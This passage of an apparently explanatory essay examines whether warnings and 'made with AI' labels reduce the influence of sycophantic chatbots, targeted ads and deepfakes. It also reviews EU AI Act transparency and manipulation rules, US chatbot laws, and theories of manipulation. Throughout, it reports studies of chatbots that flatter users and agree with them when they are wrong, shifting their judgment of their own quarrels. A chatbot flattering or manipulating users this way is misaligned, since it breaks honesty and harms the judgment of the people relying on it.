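Carrella and colleagues ran equivalence tests and concluded that the popup made no practical difference, but their margin was too wide to support this. They treated any change of less than 0.126 points as negligible. That is reasonable for the advertisements' overall ratings, but matching had added only about 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a popup that removed more than half of this advantage could also have counted as negligible. The 95% intervals for Studies 2a and 2b are consistent with a popup that halved the advantage, while the interval for Study 1 just excludes it. The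 studies do show that the popup failed to eliminate the advantage, which is the claim in the paper's title.

These figures also measure rated persuasiveness, not whether anyone changed their mind. Participants responded to statements such as "Overall, I like this ad" and "I would click on this link after seeing the ad". Someone can think an advertisement suits her without changing how she intends to vote. Researchers disagree about how well such ratings predict real influence. Carrella and colleagues defend the ratings partly with a study of anti-vaping advertisements, in which participants who found them more persuasive at the start were less susceptible to vaping much later.

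The popup's wording may have undermined the warning. It told participants that an advertisement was written to appeal to someone like them, which they could take as a recommendation, much as people can with a disclosed default. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants did. Participants also knew that the researchers had inferred their personality from surveys they had chosen to answer. They might have reacted more strongly to a company that had inferred it from their browsing.

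Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tried a different intervention in 2021. They told people about their own personality before showing them targeted advertisements, which made people better at recognizing the ones aimed at them. But the researchers measured only recognition, and the deepfake experiments show that people can recognize an attempt to influence them and still be influenced by it.

### Why these warnings did less

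Warnings may do less against sycophantic chatbots because users have few objections to what they hear. Wood and Quinn's review suggests that warned people resist mainly by thinking of objections. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots mostly argued against participants' existing opinions, so participants already had some objections to draw on. A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel, so to resist it the user has to make the other person's case. The conversation offers little help with this, since approving replies in Cheng's experiments were less likely than disapproving ones to mention the other person's point of view.

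This explanation fits the writing assistant fairly well, since its suggestions appear as possible endings to the user's own sentences. It doesn't fit the advertisements, which openly promoted a political message. People already know that political advertisements try to persuade them. The popup instead disclosed that the advertisement matched their personality, which gave them no particular reason to doubt its claims.

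**Feeling understood.** *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people chose sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood. People who read in Ibrahim's banners that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong trusted it less, but they felt about as understood, validated and cared for as everyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings changed people's considered opinion of the chatbot while its influence worked through their feelings. They compare this to human flattery, which Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found can keep affecting people who recognize that it is insincere.

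The evidence for this is indirect, because no experiment here varied the feeling of being understood on its own. In Cheng's study, replies in a warm, human-like tone influenced people's judgments of the dispute no more than replies in a neutral, machine-like one, which limits how far friendliness can explain the effect. If the influence does work through feelings, those feelings seem to come from the approval itself.

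The sycophancy banners may have failed because they were too general or warned about the wrong thing. A user who thinks she behaved well can read that the chatbot may agree with people who are wrong and conclude that the warning is for somebody else. This is the third-person effect again, which Ibrahim and colleagues mention. But Orchinik and Rand's warning was just as general and worked well. It mentioned motives and manipulation, while the sycophancy banners, like DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice about unintended bias, described a flaw that nobody intended. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of wording on the same influence.

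Warnings about flaws can work in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In two of them, people followed its bad recommendations less often when they were given precise information about its error rate or a general warning that it could be wrong. In the third, a general warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias later, when deciding alone, but it didn't stop them from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping.

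In a classification task, a person can recheck the item herself, so she has evidence that the AI hasn't influenced, as the students in the weather experiment did. In a quarrel with a friend, her evidence is mostly her own memory of events, which the chatbot has just agreed with for eight rounds.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy while it is happening. A warning banner can stay on the screen throughout a conversation without showing users which replies to discount. An honest chatbot would also agree with a user who had behaved well, so she can't tell from agreement alone whether the chatbot is flattering her. To correct for flattery, she would have to know what the chatbot would have told her if she had been wrong.

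Careful reasoning may not be enough either. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a formal model of a user whose beliefs change exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user could be drawn into false beliefs by a sycophantic chatbot. Real users reason less strictly, so the model can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the problem doesn't depend on people being careless or vain.

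When an influence is small, an experiment can miss a warning's effect on it. For the advertisements, half of the influence was less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale in two of the three studies, and the experiments were not precise enough to rule out a reduction of that size. The shorter sycophancy warning may likewise have halved the effect on people's willingness to make amends. Flattery had a large effect on how much people felt they were in the right, however, and the warnings clearly removed much less than half of it. This is the best evidence that warnings work less well against agreement than against argument, although the estimate uses a comparison group from another experiment.

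### What a stronger warning might cost

A warning strong enough to make people ignore a sycophantic chatbot could also make them ignore its useful advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it made people's choices more alike on average, not more polarized. Their choices also became more accurate where a question had a correct answer, and people became more confident in them. When the researchers made the model more sycophantic, it brought people's choices together less, so flattery had an effect, but a smaller one than the information that came with it.

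This doesn't contradict Cheng's results. When a question has a correct answer, a model can contribute something besides approval, but when a user describes a quarrel from her own side, she supplies most of the facts. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* explicitly leaves open the possibility of harm in politics and in conflicts between people. The two studies disagree about how the market affects flattery. Cheng and colleagues think companies have little reason to reduce it, because people trust flattering models more and want to use them again. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* finds little evidence that market forces or users' choices push models toward more harmful flattery. Cheng's evidence is what people said they would do after a single exchange, which is a weak guide to which chatbot they will use a year later.

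Ibrahim and colleagues would rather change the chatbot than rely on warnings. They suggest it could present several perspectives, or ask questions that help the user think through a conflict before approving of anything. If a user described a quarrel with a friend, the chatbot might ask how the friend would describe it. That would prompt the user to consider the opposite side, as Mussweiler's experts did when they listed arguments against an anchor.

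## Rules that make AI identify itself, and what the labels do

Most lawmakers have started by requiring warnings rather than changes to the chatbot itself, usually the simplest kind of warning, a label that identifies the chatbot as AI. The broadest of these laws is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026. Some American states have similar rules for companion chatbots, which people use as a friend or partner.

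### The four duties in Article 50

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses one in its work. If a newspaper makes a picture with an image generator, the generator's maker is the provider and the newspaper is the deployer. Article 50 gives each two duties. The table follows the guidelines on the article in the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

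| Duty | Who bears it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | The AI is obvious |
| Mark AI-generated or altered images, video, audio and text so that software can detect them | Provider | Routine editing help, or changes that don't substantially alter the original |
| Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by physical characteristics | Deployer | – |
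| Label deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for (art and satire need only a less intrusive label) |

Each duty also has an exception for systems that the law authorizes for fighting crime. The information must be clear and must reach people no later than their first contact with the system or the content. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

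Providers had until December 2, 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were on the market before August 2. The other duties applied immediately to both old and new systems. Nobody has to go back and label a deepfake made before August 2.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The European Commission (2026) approved the English text on July 20 but put off formal adoption until every language version was ready. By November 5, the translations were available from the page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

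### When AI is obvious

A provider doesn't have to identify its system as AI if that would already be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt is left. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, and so does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A chatbot open to the general public doesn't qualify, because its users may include children or others who could mistake it for a person. The Commission adds that people can know chatbots exist and still not recognize one.

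As a result, most people who see these notices will not need them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% of people who saw no label already knew they had talked to a chatbot. The Commission accepts some unnecessary notices to protect the minority who don't know, but it also wants to avoid "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often. It therefore considers one prominent notice at the start to be usually enough, but expects reminders in riskier cases, such as companion chatbots, systems used by children, and financial or health advice. Providers must also make sure a system identifies itself as AI when someone asks.

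The guidelines go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and also whom it is acting for. A tenant who gets a message from her landlord's AI agent would know whose interests it serves, which helps her guess what the landlord wants from her.

### What Article 50 leaves out

Article 50 doesn't require a visible notice for several influences covered in earlier sections. The European Commission lists text auto-completion among the systems that don't interact directly with people, so a provider doesn't have to tell users that a writing assistant like the one in Williams-Ceci's experiments is an AI. People who make deepfakes for personal reasons don't have to label them, even if they post them on social media. Platforms that only pass on other people's deepfakes have no duty under Article 50 either, though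 the Commission encourages them to preserve existing labels.

The exception for reviewed text may be the largest gap. A campaign could have an AI write an article on a new tax, get an editor to check it properly, and publish it without a label. The exception makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers that nobody has checked the text, but less sense if it is meant to protect them from persuasion, because a careful editor is unlikely to make an article less persuasive.

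Labeling only some content can also mislead people about the rest. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that putting warnings on some false headlines made people consider the other false headlines more accurate. People who get used to AI labels might similarly assume that an unlabeled video is real.

### The code of practice

Article 50 doesn't specify how to mark or label content. On June 10, 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by six independent experts, that fills in the details. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes two sections, one on providers' machine-readable marks and one on deployers' labels for deepfakes and public-interest text. The code doesn't cover the notices that chatbots must give. Deployers who sign it commit to using an official EU icon or an equivalent label, according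 to the law firm Slaughter and May.

Companies have good reason to sign the code, because regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it, while other companies must show by other means that they comply. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories by November 18, of which 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the providers' section. PPC Land reported that Meta, when signing, warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people".

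### Reminders from companion chatbots

New York was the first American state to regulate companion chatbots, in its 2025 budget. The law took effect in November 2025. Pluribus News reports that companies must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human, and must refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. In a long conversation, the reminder must appear at least every three hours.

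California followed with SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It also exempts obvious AI, requiring a notice only if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. The rules are stricter for users the company knows are minors. The company must tell them they are talking to an AI, and the chatbot must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

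These reminders are meant partly to interrupt long sessions and limit emotional dependence, a different aim from reducing persuasion. Someone can know that her companion is a program and still be unable to stop using it. The AI-only banner in Ibrahim's experiment changed little, but people saw it in only one conversation, so the experiment couldn't measure what reminders do over months of use.

### The old penalty for being a machine

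Earlier research gave lawmakers some reason to expect identity labels to matter. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls. Chatbots sold as much as skilled salespeople when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

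Other researchers found that people rated news, health messages and appeals for donations lower when they thought AI had written them. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that people distrusted headlines labeled as AI-generated, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed AI had done all the work.

Most of these studies measured what people thought of a text or its source. As in the deepfake and sycophancy experiments, people can think less of a source and still be influenced by it. Luo's team did measure purchases, but the chatbot in those sales calls depended on customers staying on the line and talking to it, which a written argument doesn't.

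### Labeling an argument

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labeling a message as AI-generated changes how persuasive it is. In July 2024 the researchers recruited 1,725 Americans and gave each one a message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose policies that few people had strong views on, so that the messages could more easily change opinions. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected only factual errors. The analysis covered the 1,601 people who passed an attention check.

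One group read that an expert AI model had written the message, another read that a human policy expert had written it, and a third read nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message. Support rose by 9.74 points on average.

Most participants believed the label they saw, including 94.6% of those shown the AI label and 89.3% of those shown the human one. But the AI label made no significant difference to how far people's opinions moved. The shift was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the average shift. The researchers planned their sample to detect a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels, and the interval rules out a difference that large between the AI label and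 no label. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Messages with the AI label persuaded people slightly less than those with the human label (by 1.04 points), but this could easily be due to chance. Among people who believed the labels, the gap was 1.82 points and close to significant (p = 0.063). If that gap is real, it may be because labeling a message as written by a human expert made it slightly more persuasive. Article 50 wouldn't have this effect, because it doesn't require anyone to label human writing.

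The experiment is a limited test of the law. Its label described the AI as an "expert", which may have made the message more credible than a plain AI label would. Each policy had only one message, and the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which people may judge on their merits regardless of who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues think a label might matter more for emotional or personal appeals.

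Conversations have given similar results. In 2025 Esther Boissin and colleagues reported an experiment in which a chatbot argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert. The conversations weakened people's beliefs in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Here the chatbot's influence was beneficial, because it was arguing against false beliefs.

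### Labels on true and false posts

A label might still be useful if it made people more careful about false information. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested this in a 2024 survey of 433 people in China. Each participant read eight posts on food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media site. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, basing half on expert corrections of rumors and half on the rumors themselves. Randomly selected posts carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's reliability from 1 to 5.

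In the researchers' statistical model, the label lowered credibility ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.7. Without labels, people rated true posts about 0.8 points higher than false ones. With labels, they rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the label led readers to think of machines as objective, which helped false posts that sounded factual. It may also have made true posts seem cold, or less like the work of an accountable expert. People with more negative attitudes toward AI penalized labeled true posts more. On the food posts, the label still boosted false ones among these people, but by less.

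The wording might also have contributed. A notice that content "was detected" as AI-generated implies that a system examined the post, and readers may have taken this as a sign that someone had checked it.

This result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Lin and Zhang know of no earlier study that found this pattern, and most earlier studies found that labels lower credibility regardless of the content. Their study used only eight posts, and most participants were young and had a university degree. It measured how credible the posts seemed, not whether people came to believe the claims. But it shows that a label can make people worse at judging content.

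### Why the source alone changes so little

One explanation is that people already know they're dealing with AI. That fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but it can't explain the result from Gallegos and colleagues. Of the people who saw no label in that study, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. The label gave most people new information, and they believed it, but it didn't affect how much the message persuaded them.

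A better explanation is that knowing an AI wrote a text doesn't reveal the text's purpose. For example, someone who learns that an AI wrote a leaflet in favor of closing a local hospital still doesn't know whether it comes from the health department, a property developer or a student practicing essay writing. Under Friestad and Wright's model, people resist persuasion when they recognize a motive or a tactic, and a "made with AI" label reveals neither.

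The label also doesn't indicate which way to correct, a problem Wilson's students also had with their ID numbers. Some people think of AI as careless and others think of it as impartial, so the same label could lead one reader to discount a message and another to trust it more. Gallegos and colleagues considered both possibilities before they ran their experiment. If readers adjust in opposite directions, the average effect could be close to zero even though the label affects many of them. The evidence for this is thin, because Gallegos and colleagues found no differences by party, education, knowledge of the topic or experience with AI. They did find a difference by age, with older people reacting more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

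Sometimes ignoring the label is reasonable. If a message cites a real study showing that a policy saves lives, the study supports the policy equally well when an AI cites it. A deepfake, however, proves nothing once viewers know it is fake. This is probably why specific deepfake warnings removed more than half of a fake confession's effect, while the label on a written argument removed almost none. Article 50 requires both kinds of label, but the case for labeling deepfakes is much stronger if the aim is to reduce influence.

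### The case for labels

Supporters of labels have reasons that don't depend on whether labels make people harder to persuade.

The simplest argument for these rules is that people have a right to know. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* reports that EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen, announcing the code, said Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. On this view, a company that lets someone think she is talking to a person wrongs her even if she would have made the same decision had she known. Labels do protect this right. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the share of people who knew that an AI had written the message rose from 31% to 94.6% when it was labeled.

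Labels also let people choose not to engage. Someone who learns at the start of a call that the voice is a machine can hang up or ask for a person. Experiments on persuasion can't measure this benefit well, because the researchers pay participants to read the message or finish the conversation. The customers in Luo's study were free to end the call, and the disclosure changed their behavior a great deal. The disclosure may have made them worse off if the offers were good, but supporters of labels would say that this was for the customers to decide.

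A machine-readable mark can also help platforms, researchers and the police trace content and hold people accountable for it, even if no reader ever notices the mark. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Karen Massin (2026), who heads Google's public policy work in the EU, points to the company's watermarking technology, SynthID, and its work on an industry standard for tracking content. If thousands of accounts post pictures with the same kind of mark, investigators can find out that the pictures came from one company's system. This works only if the people behind the accounts use a system that marks its output, and determined people can look for a system that doesn't.

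Labels help most when it isn't obvious that AI is involved. Most people who open a chatbot's website know they will be talking to AI, but there are fewer clues in a phone call, an email or a social media account that argues about politics. The Rauchfleisch and Jungherr experiment provides little evidence about these cases. Gallegos and colleagues' study is more relevant because many participants did not know who had written the message, and it found no reduction in persuasion. But it tested only a single short text, and someone who learns that a friend of several months is an automated account might react much more strongly.

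These are good reasons to keep identity labels. They don't show that recognizing AI reduces the risk of manipulation, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) claims when it says that doing so reduces "the risk of deception and manipulation". A label can stop people from being deceived about who is speaking, but the experiments give little reason to think it makes them less open to the speaker's influence.

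### Requiring companies to disclose a purpose

Disclosing a chatbot's purpose halved its persuasive effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The EU already requires similar disclosure for political advertising. Under Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, political ads must be labeled as such. The label must name the sponsor and the election or legislation the ad concerns, and state whether the ad targets particular people. Readers must also be able to find a fuller notice with details such as how much the sponsor spent.

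For a chatbot, such a rule might produce a notice like "The Road Builders' Association pays for this chatbot, which has instructions to argue for the new bypass." That would give users the source, purpose and direction of the influence, much like the notice that worked. Adding that the message targets people like them would probably help little, judging by Carrella's experiments.

The regulation defines political advertising broadly enough that it could plausibly cover a campaign's chatbot. An advertisement's purpose is easy to state because it has a sponsor and a fixed text. But a general-purpose chatbot answers questions about thousands of subjects, and there may be no one paying for any particular answer. If it leans toward one side because of its training, there is no sponsor to name. A duty to disclose purposes would therefore work best for chatbots that companies, parties or governments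 set up to promote something, and it would depend on those organizations telling the truth.

Such a duty can also have side effects. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU when the regulation began to apply, saying its requirements were too difficult to meet. Campaigns lost an important way to reach voters, including those with nothing to hide. Companies might likewise stop offering chatbots that discuss politics, though some people might welcome that.

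### Regulating what chatbots do

New York has gone beyond requiring disclosure. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that on October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which prohibits a dozen kinds of chatbot behavior toward minors starting January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, which summarized several of the prohibitions before the signing, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, claim to have a relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, or engage in flattery or sycophancy.

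The law covers more than companion apps. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), it applies to AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", with exceptions for uses such as customer service if the chatbot can't discuss anything else. It protects minors and anyone whose age the company has not checked. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies will have to offer more than one way to check a user's age, including one that doesn't require a government ID. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, and courts could order a company to shut the chatbot down.

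A rule that stops a chatbot from flattering a teenager removes the influence at its source, at least if the company follows it, so it doesn't rely on users to notice the influence and correct for it. Warnings about sycophancy left most of its effect on people's judgment of their own conflicts intact, and a teenager is hardly better able to resist flattery than the adults in those experiments.

The law will be hard to apply, however, because a chatbot that tells a student her essay is excellent may be flattering her or may be right. To avoid penalties, a company might make its chatbot so cautious that it stops giving encouragement or honest praise. The law also leaves out adults who have proved their age, although the experiments on sycophancy found large effects on adults. Nobody can yet know how well the law works, because it has not taken effect.

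### Finding influences that users don't notice

Someone has to check whether companies follow rules about purpose or behavior. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of Article 50. That works for a missing label, which a user might spot, but poorly for an influence that users don't notice and so have no reason to complain about.

An independent audit doesn't depend on users. According to Levy, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law in September 2026 under which chatbot developers must work out how their systems could harm children, explain what they have done to prevent this, and undergo an independent audit. Auditors could use the same approach to look for persuasion or flattery.

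An auditor, unlike a user, can find out what the chatbot would have said in other circumstances. For example, the auditor can describe a quarrel between two friends to the chatbot, once from each friend's point of view. If it tells each friend that she was right, it is flattering them. Cheng's team did something similar on a larger scale when they gave models disputes that other people had already judged. To measure persuasion, an auditor could have some people discuss a policy with the chatbot and others discuss something unrelated, as Hackenburg's teams did, and then compare their opinions.

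Measuring persuasion this way is expensive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr needed 1,500 people to compare three notices on one chatbot. An audit also describes only the version tested, and a company may change its system several times a year, so audits would have to be repeated. A chatbot that adapts to each user may treat a tester differently from a lonely teenager who has talked to it every night for months. Auditors would need access to the system's instructions and to records of real conversations, which raises privacy problems.

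## Legal tests that depend on whether a person was aware

An audit can show that a chatbot flatters its users, but to penalize the company, a regulator must also show that the flattery breaks a law. In the European Union, the rules that come closest to covering it are those against manipulation. Whether they apply to a company that has posted a notice about its chatbot's behavior depends partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

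### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as covertly steering someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Their best argument compares manipulation with persuasion and coercion. Someone persuaded by a friend to see a doctor and someone threatened by a mugger both know what is moving them, even though the mugger's victim has no good options. The target of manipulation doesn't know, so someone else has in effect made part of the decision for her. This would explain why people feel used when they find out they were manipulated. It would also explain why disclosure should help, since a person who can see an influence can weigh it like anything else.

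Robert Noggle and Michael Klenk think influence can be manipulative even when it isn't hidden. Noggle's examples include guilt trips and nagging. Suppose a man tells his mother that if she loved him, she would lend him money. She sees what he is doing and thinks the loan is a bad idea, but lends him the money anyway. Noggle argues that trickery and pressure both work by getting people to make a mistake. Trickery gives them a false belief or a misplaced feeling, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgment, which people can do knowingly.

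Klenk focuses instead on the influencer's attitude, arguing that a manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons for acting. Hiding the method is often useful but not essential. This account fits chatbots well, because a company can train one to give whatever replies users rate highly without anyone planning to deceive them. It may be too broad, though, since an advertiser who picks a catchy tune doesn't care about the listener's reasons either.

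Defenders of the hidden-influence view could call the son's guilt trip a mild form of coercion, which would make the dispute partly about words. The dispute is about more than words when a company discloses an influence that keeps working. In Ibrahim's experiment, a warning banner did little to stop a chatbot's flattery from making people surer that they were right. If manipulation must be hidden, and the banner revealed it, then the chatbot was no longer manipulating people, even though it affected their judgment almost as much as before.

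Susser and his coauthors could answer that the banner revealed only a general tendency, and that users still couldn't tell which replies were flattery or how those replies affected them. That is plausible, but on that view hardly any label would stop an influence from being manipulative, because almost none show people the effect on themselves. The theory would then give much less support to disclosure as a remedy.

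### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

The AI Act requires labels under Article 50, and Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in harmful ways. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Fines for violating it can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a missing label. A regulator must prove several conditions together, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls a high threshold.

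The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques act below the level of consciousness, for example by flashing an image too briefly for viewers to notice or masking a spoken message with other sounds. They are the clearest case of hidden influence, but failed replications of anchoring by flashed numbers suggest they may not be powerful.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ban describe manipulative techniques as ones that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. An unlabeled deepfake used to fool people could count as a deceptive technique. The Commission reads the ban as covering more than deliberate manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a company can break the ban without intending harm, unless the manipulation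 was incidental and the company took suitable steps to prevent it.

The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior. The Commission's first draft covered only systems intended to do this. The final text also covers systems that have this effect, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it didn't intend the distortion. But the distortion must be substantial and go beyond lawful persuasion.

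Under the article, a technique materially distorts people's behavior if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. If a chatbot selling loans hides the penalty for repaying early, it impairs every borrower's ability to make an informed decision, but it does not distort the behavior of those who would have signed anyway.

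The distorted behavior must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can affect the person, someone else or a group. The Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, whether it builds up over time, and how vulnerable the affected people are. A music service that detects a listener's mood and suggests songs to match would be allowed if it avoids playing her too many depressing songs. The Commission also expects a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behavior and the harm.

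The requirement of significant harm probably puts most political persuasion outside the prohibition. Even when a chatbot hides its aim, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's did, it is hard to show that someone who comes to favor a policy has been significantly harmed. The Commission does count subliminal techniques that shape opinions and values as well as decisions, but a regulator would still have to show harm. As the Future of Privacy Forum observes, targeting voters by automated profiling could significantly affect them without significantly harming them.

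### People who know and still can't resist

Article 5(1)(a) mentions consciousness only in connection with subliminal techniques. An explanatory passage before the articles, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, includes among harmful techniques those that people don't notice, and also cases where people are aware of a technique but "can still be deceived or are not able to control or resist" it. Judges use recitals to interpret an EU law, though a recital can't override the text of an article. This one contradicts nothing in Article 5(1)(a), so regulators have a good argument that awareness alone is no defense.

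The recital is thus consistent with Noggle's and Klenk's views. People who are deceived by a technique despite being aware of it are like the viewers who recognized the Carter confession as fake and still relied on it, while those who can't resist a technique are like the mother who makes the loan.

The Commission accepts in its guidelines that the ban covers people who are aware of the influence. But in several of its examples, being open helps a company avoid the ban. An AI system that appeals to people's emotions falls outside the ban if it is transparent and gives accurate information. A generative system that misleads people by hallucinating (producing false statements by mistake) doesn't break the ban if its provider has told users that this can happen. The Commission also recommends transparency and user controls as ways to stay within the law.

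These positions are compatible if openness usually leaves people able to decide for themselves and the recital covers the exceptions. They conflict if a company can rely on a notice that made no difference. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) do not settle this. Like the guidelines on Article 50, they are not binding. Their examples are indicative, and authorities must judge each case on its facts.

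### The average consumer

Much of the wording of Article 5(1)(a) comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care people can reasonably expect of a trader, called "professional diligence", and materially distorts or is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behavior.

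The average-consumer test predates the directive. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a German company that sold its eggs as "six-grain", although the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. The Court told national judges to consider what an average consumer who was "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" would expect from such a label. Judges could normally decide this without commissioning a survey. The test therefore depends on how attentive the law expects shoppers to be, which may differ from how attentive they are.

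An observant and circumspect person reads disclosure notices and acts on them, so a judge would probably assume that she had taken in a notice like the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study. Some participants in that study couldn't recall the notice.

The directive softens the test in two ways. If a practice is likely to distort the behavior only of a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, judges ask how it would affect an average member of that group. The directive also prohibits aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair people's freedom of choice. The law protects a customer whose salesman won't leave her house until she signs, even though she knows what he is doing. European consumer law therefore doesn't require an unfair influence to be hidden.

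Critics of the average-consumer test doubt that even an attentive person can protect herself online. *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes the argument from "digital asymmetry", which holds that companies control what people see and use techniques too complex for the average consumer to understand or counteract. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the test may not help when an AI system writes a different message for each person, because no average consumer receives that message.

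### Cognitive biases in Compass Banca

In November 2024, the Court of Justice considered how the average consumer thinks in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22). An Italian bank had offered people personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies, and customers signed for both at once. Italy's competition authority considered this aggressive, partly because customers might think they couldn't have the loan without the insurance. It wanted the bank to leave some time between the signatures, and fined the bank when it refused.

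The Italian judges called this framing, using the word more broadly than in the disease problem, where both descriptions meant the same thing. They asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is the fully rational person of economic theory or someone with ordinary mental limits.

The Court kept its 1998 definition, but added that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair a person's ability to decide. It also held that offering a loan and an unrelated insurance policy together is not automatically aggressive or unfair, so an authority has to examine what the particular trader did. If the authority finds the practice unfair, it may order a cooling-off period between the two contracts, unless another remedy would work equally well and restrict the business less.

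After the ruling, a company can no longer argue that a well-informed person is by definition immune to bias. The framing effects that LeBoeuf and Shafir found in students had already made that argument weak. An authority must still do more than name a bias. It has to show that the practice was likely to distort the decision of a reasonably careful person, and the Court didn't specify how much psychological evidence that takes.

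The Court also approved a remedy that doesn't depend on telling people anything, which is to give customers a few days away from the bank to compare policies or ask a relative. The one-minute wait that Steffel's team tried gave people nothing new to consider, which may be why it didn't help.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would keep

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would carry over the substance of the general unfairness test, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the existing list of banned practices. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state, replacing 27 national versions of the rules. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions.

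Before the proposal, groups had argued over whether to redefine the "average consumer." In its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC, Europe's main consumer organization, called for a definition that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. The technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2025) warned that a new definition would create vague standards. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), the Brussels research center CERRE said a new definition was unnecessary and suggested writing recent court rulings into the law. The DSA Observatory (2026) proposed making the exploitation of people's digital vulnerability a breach of professional diligence, which would shift attention from the shopper's abilities to the company's conduct.

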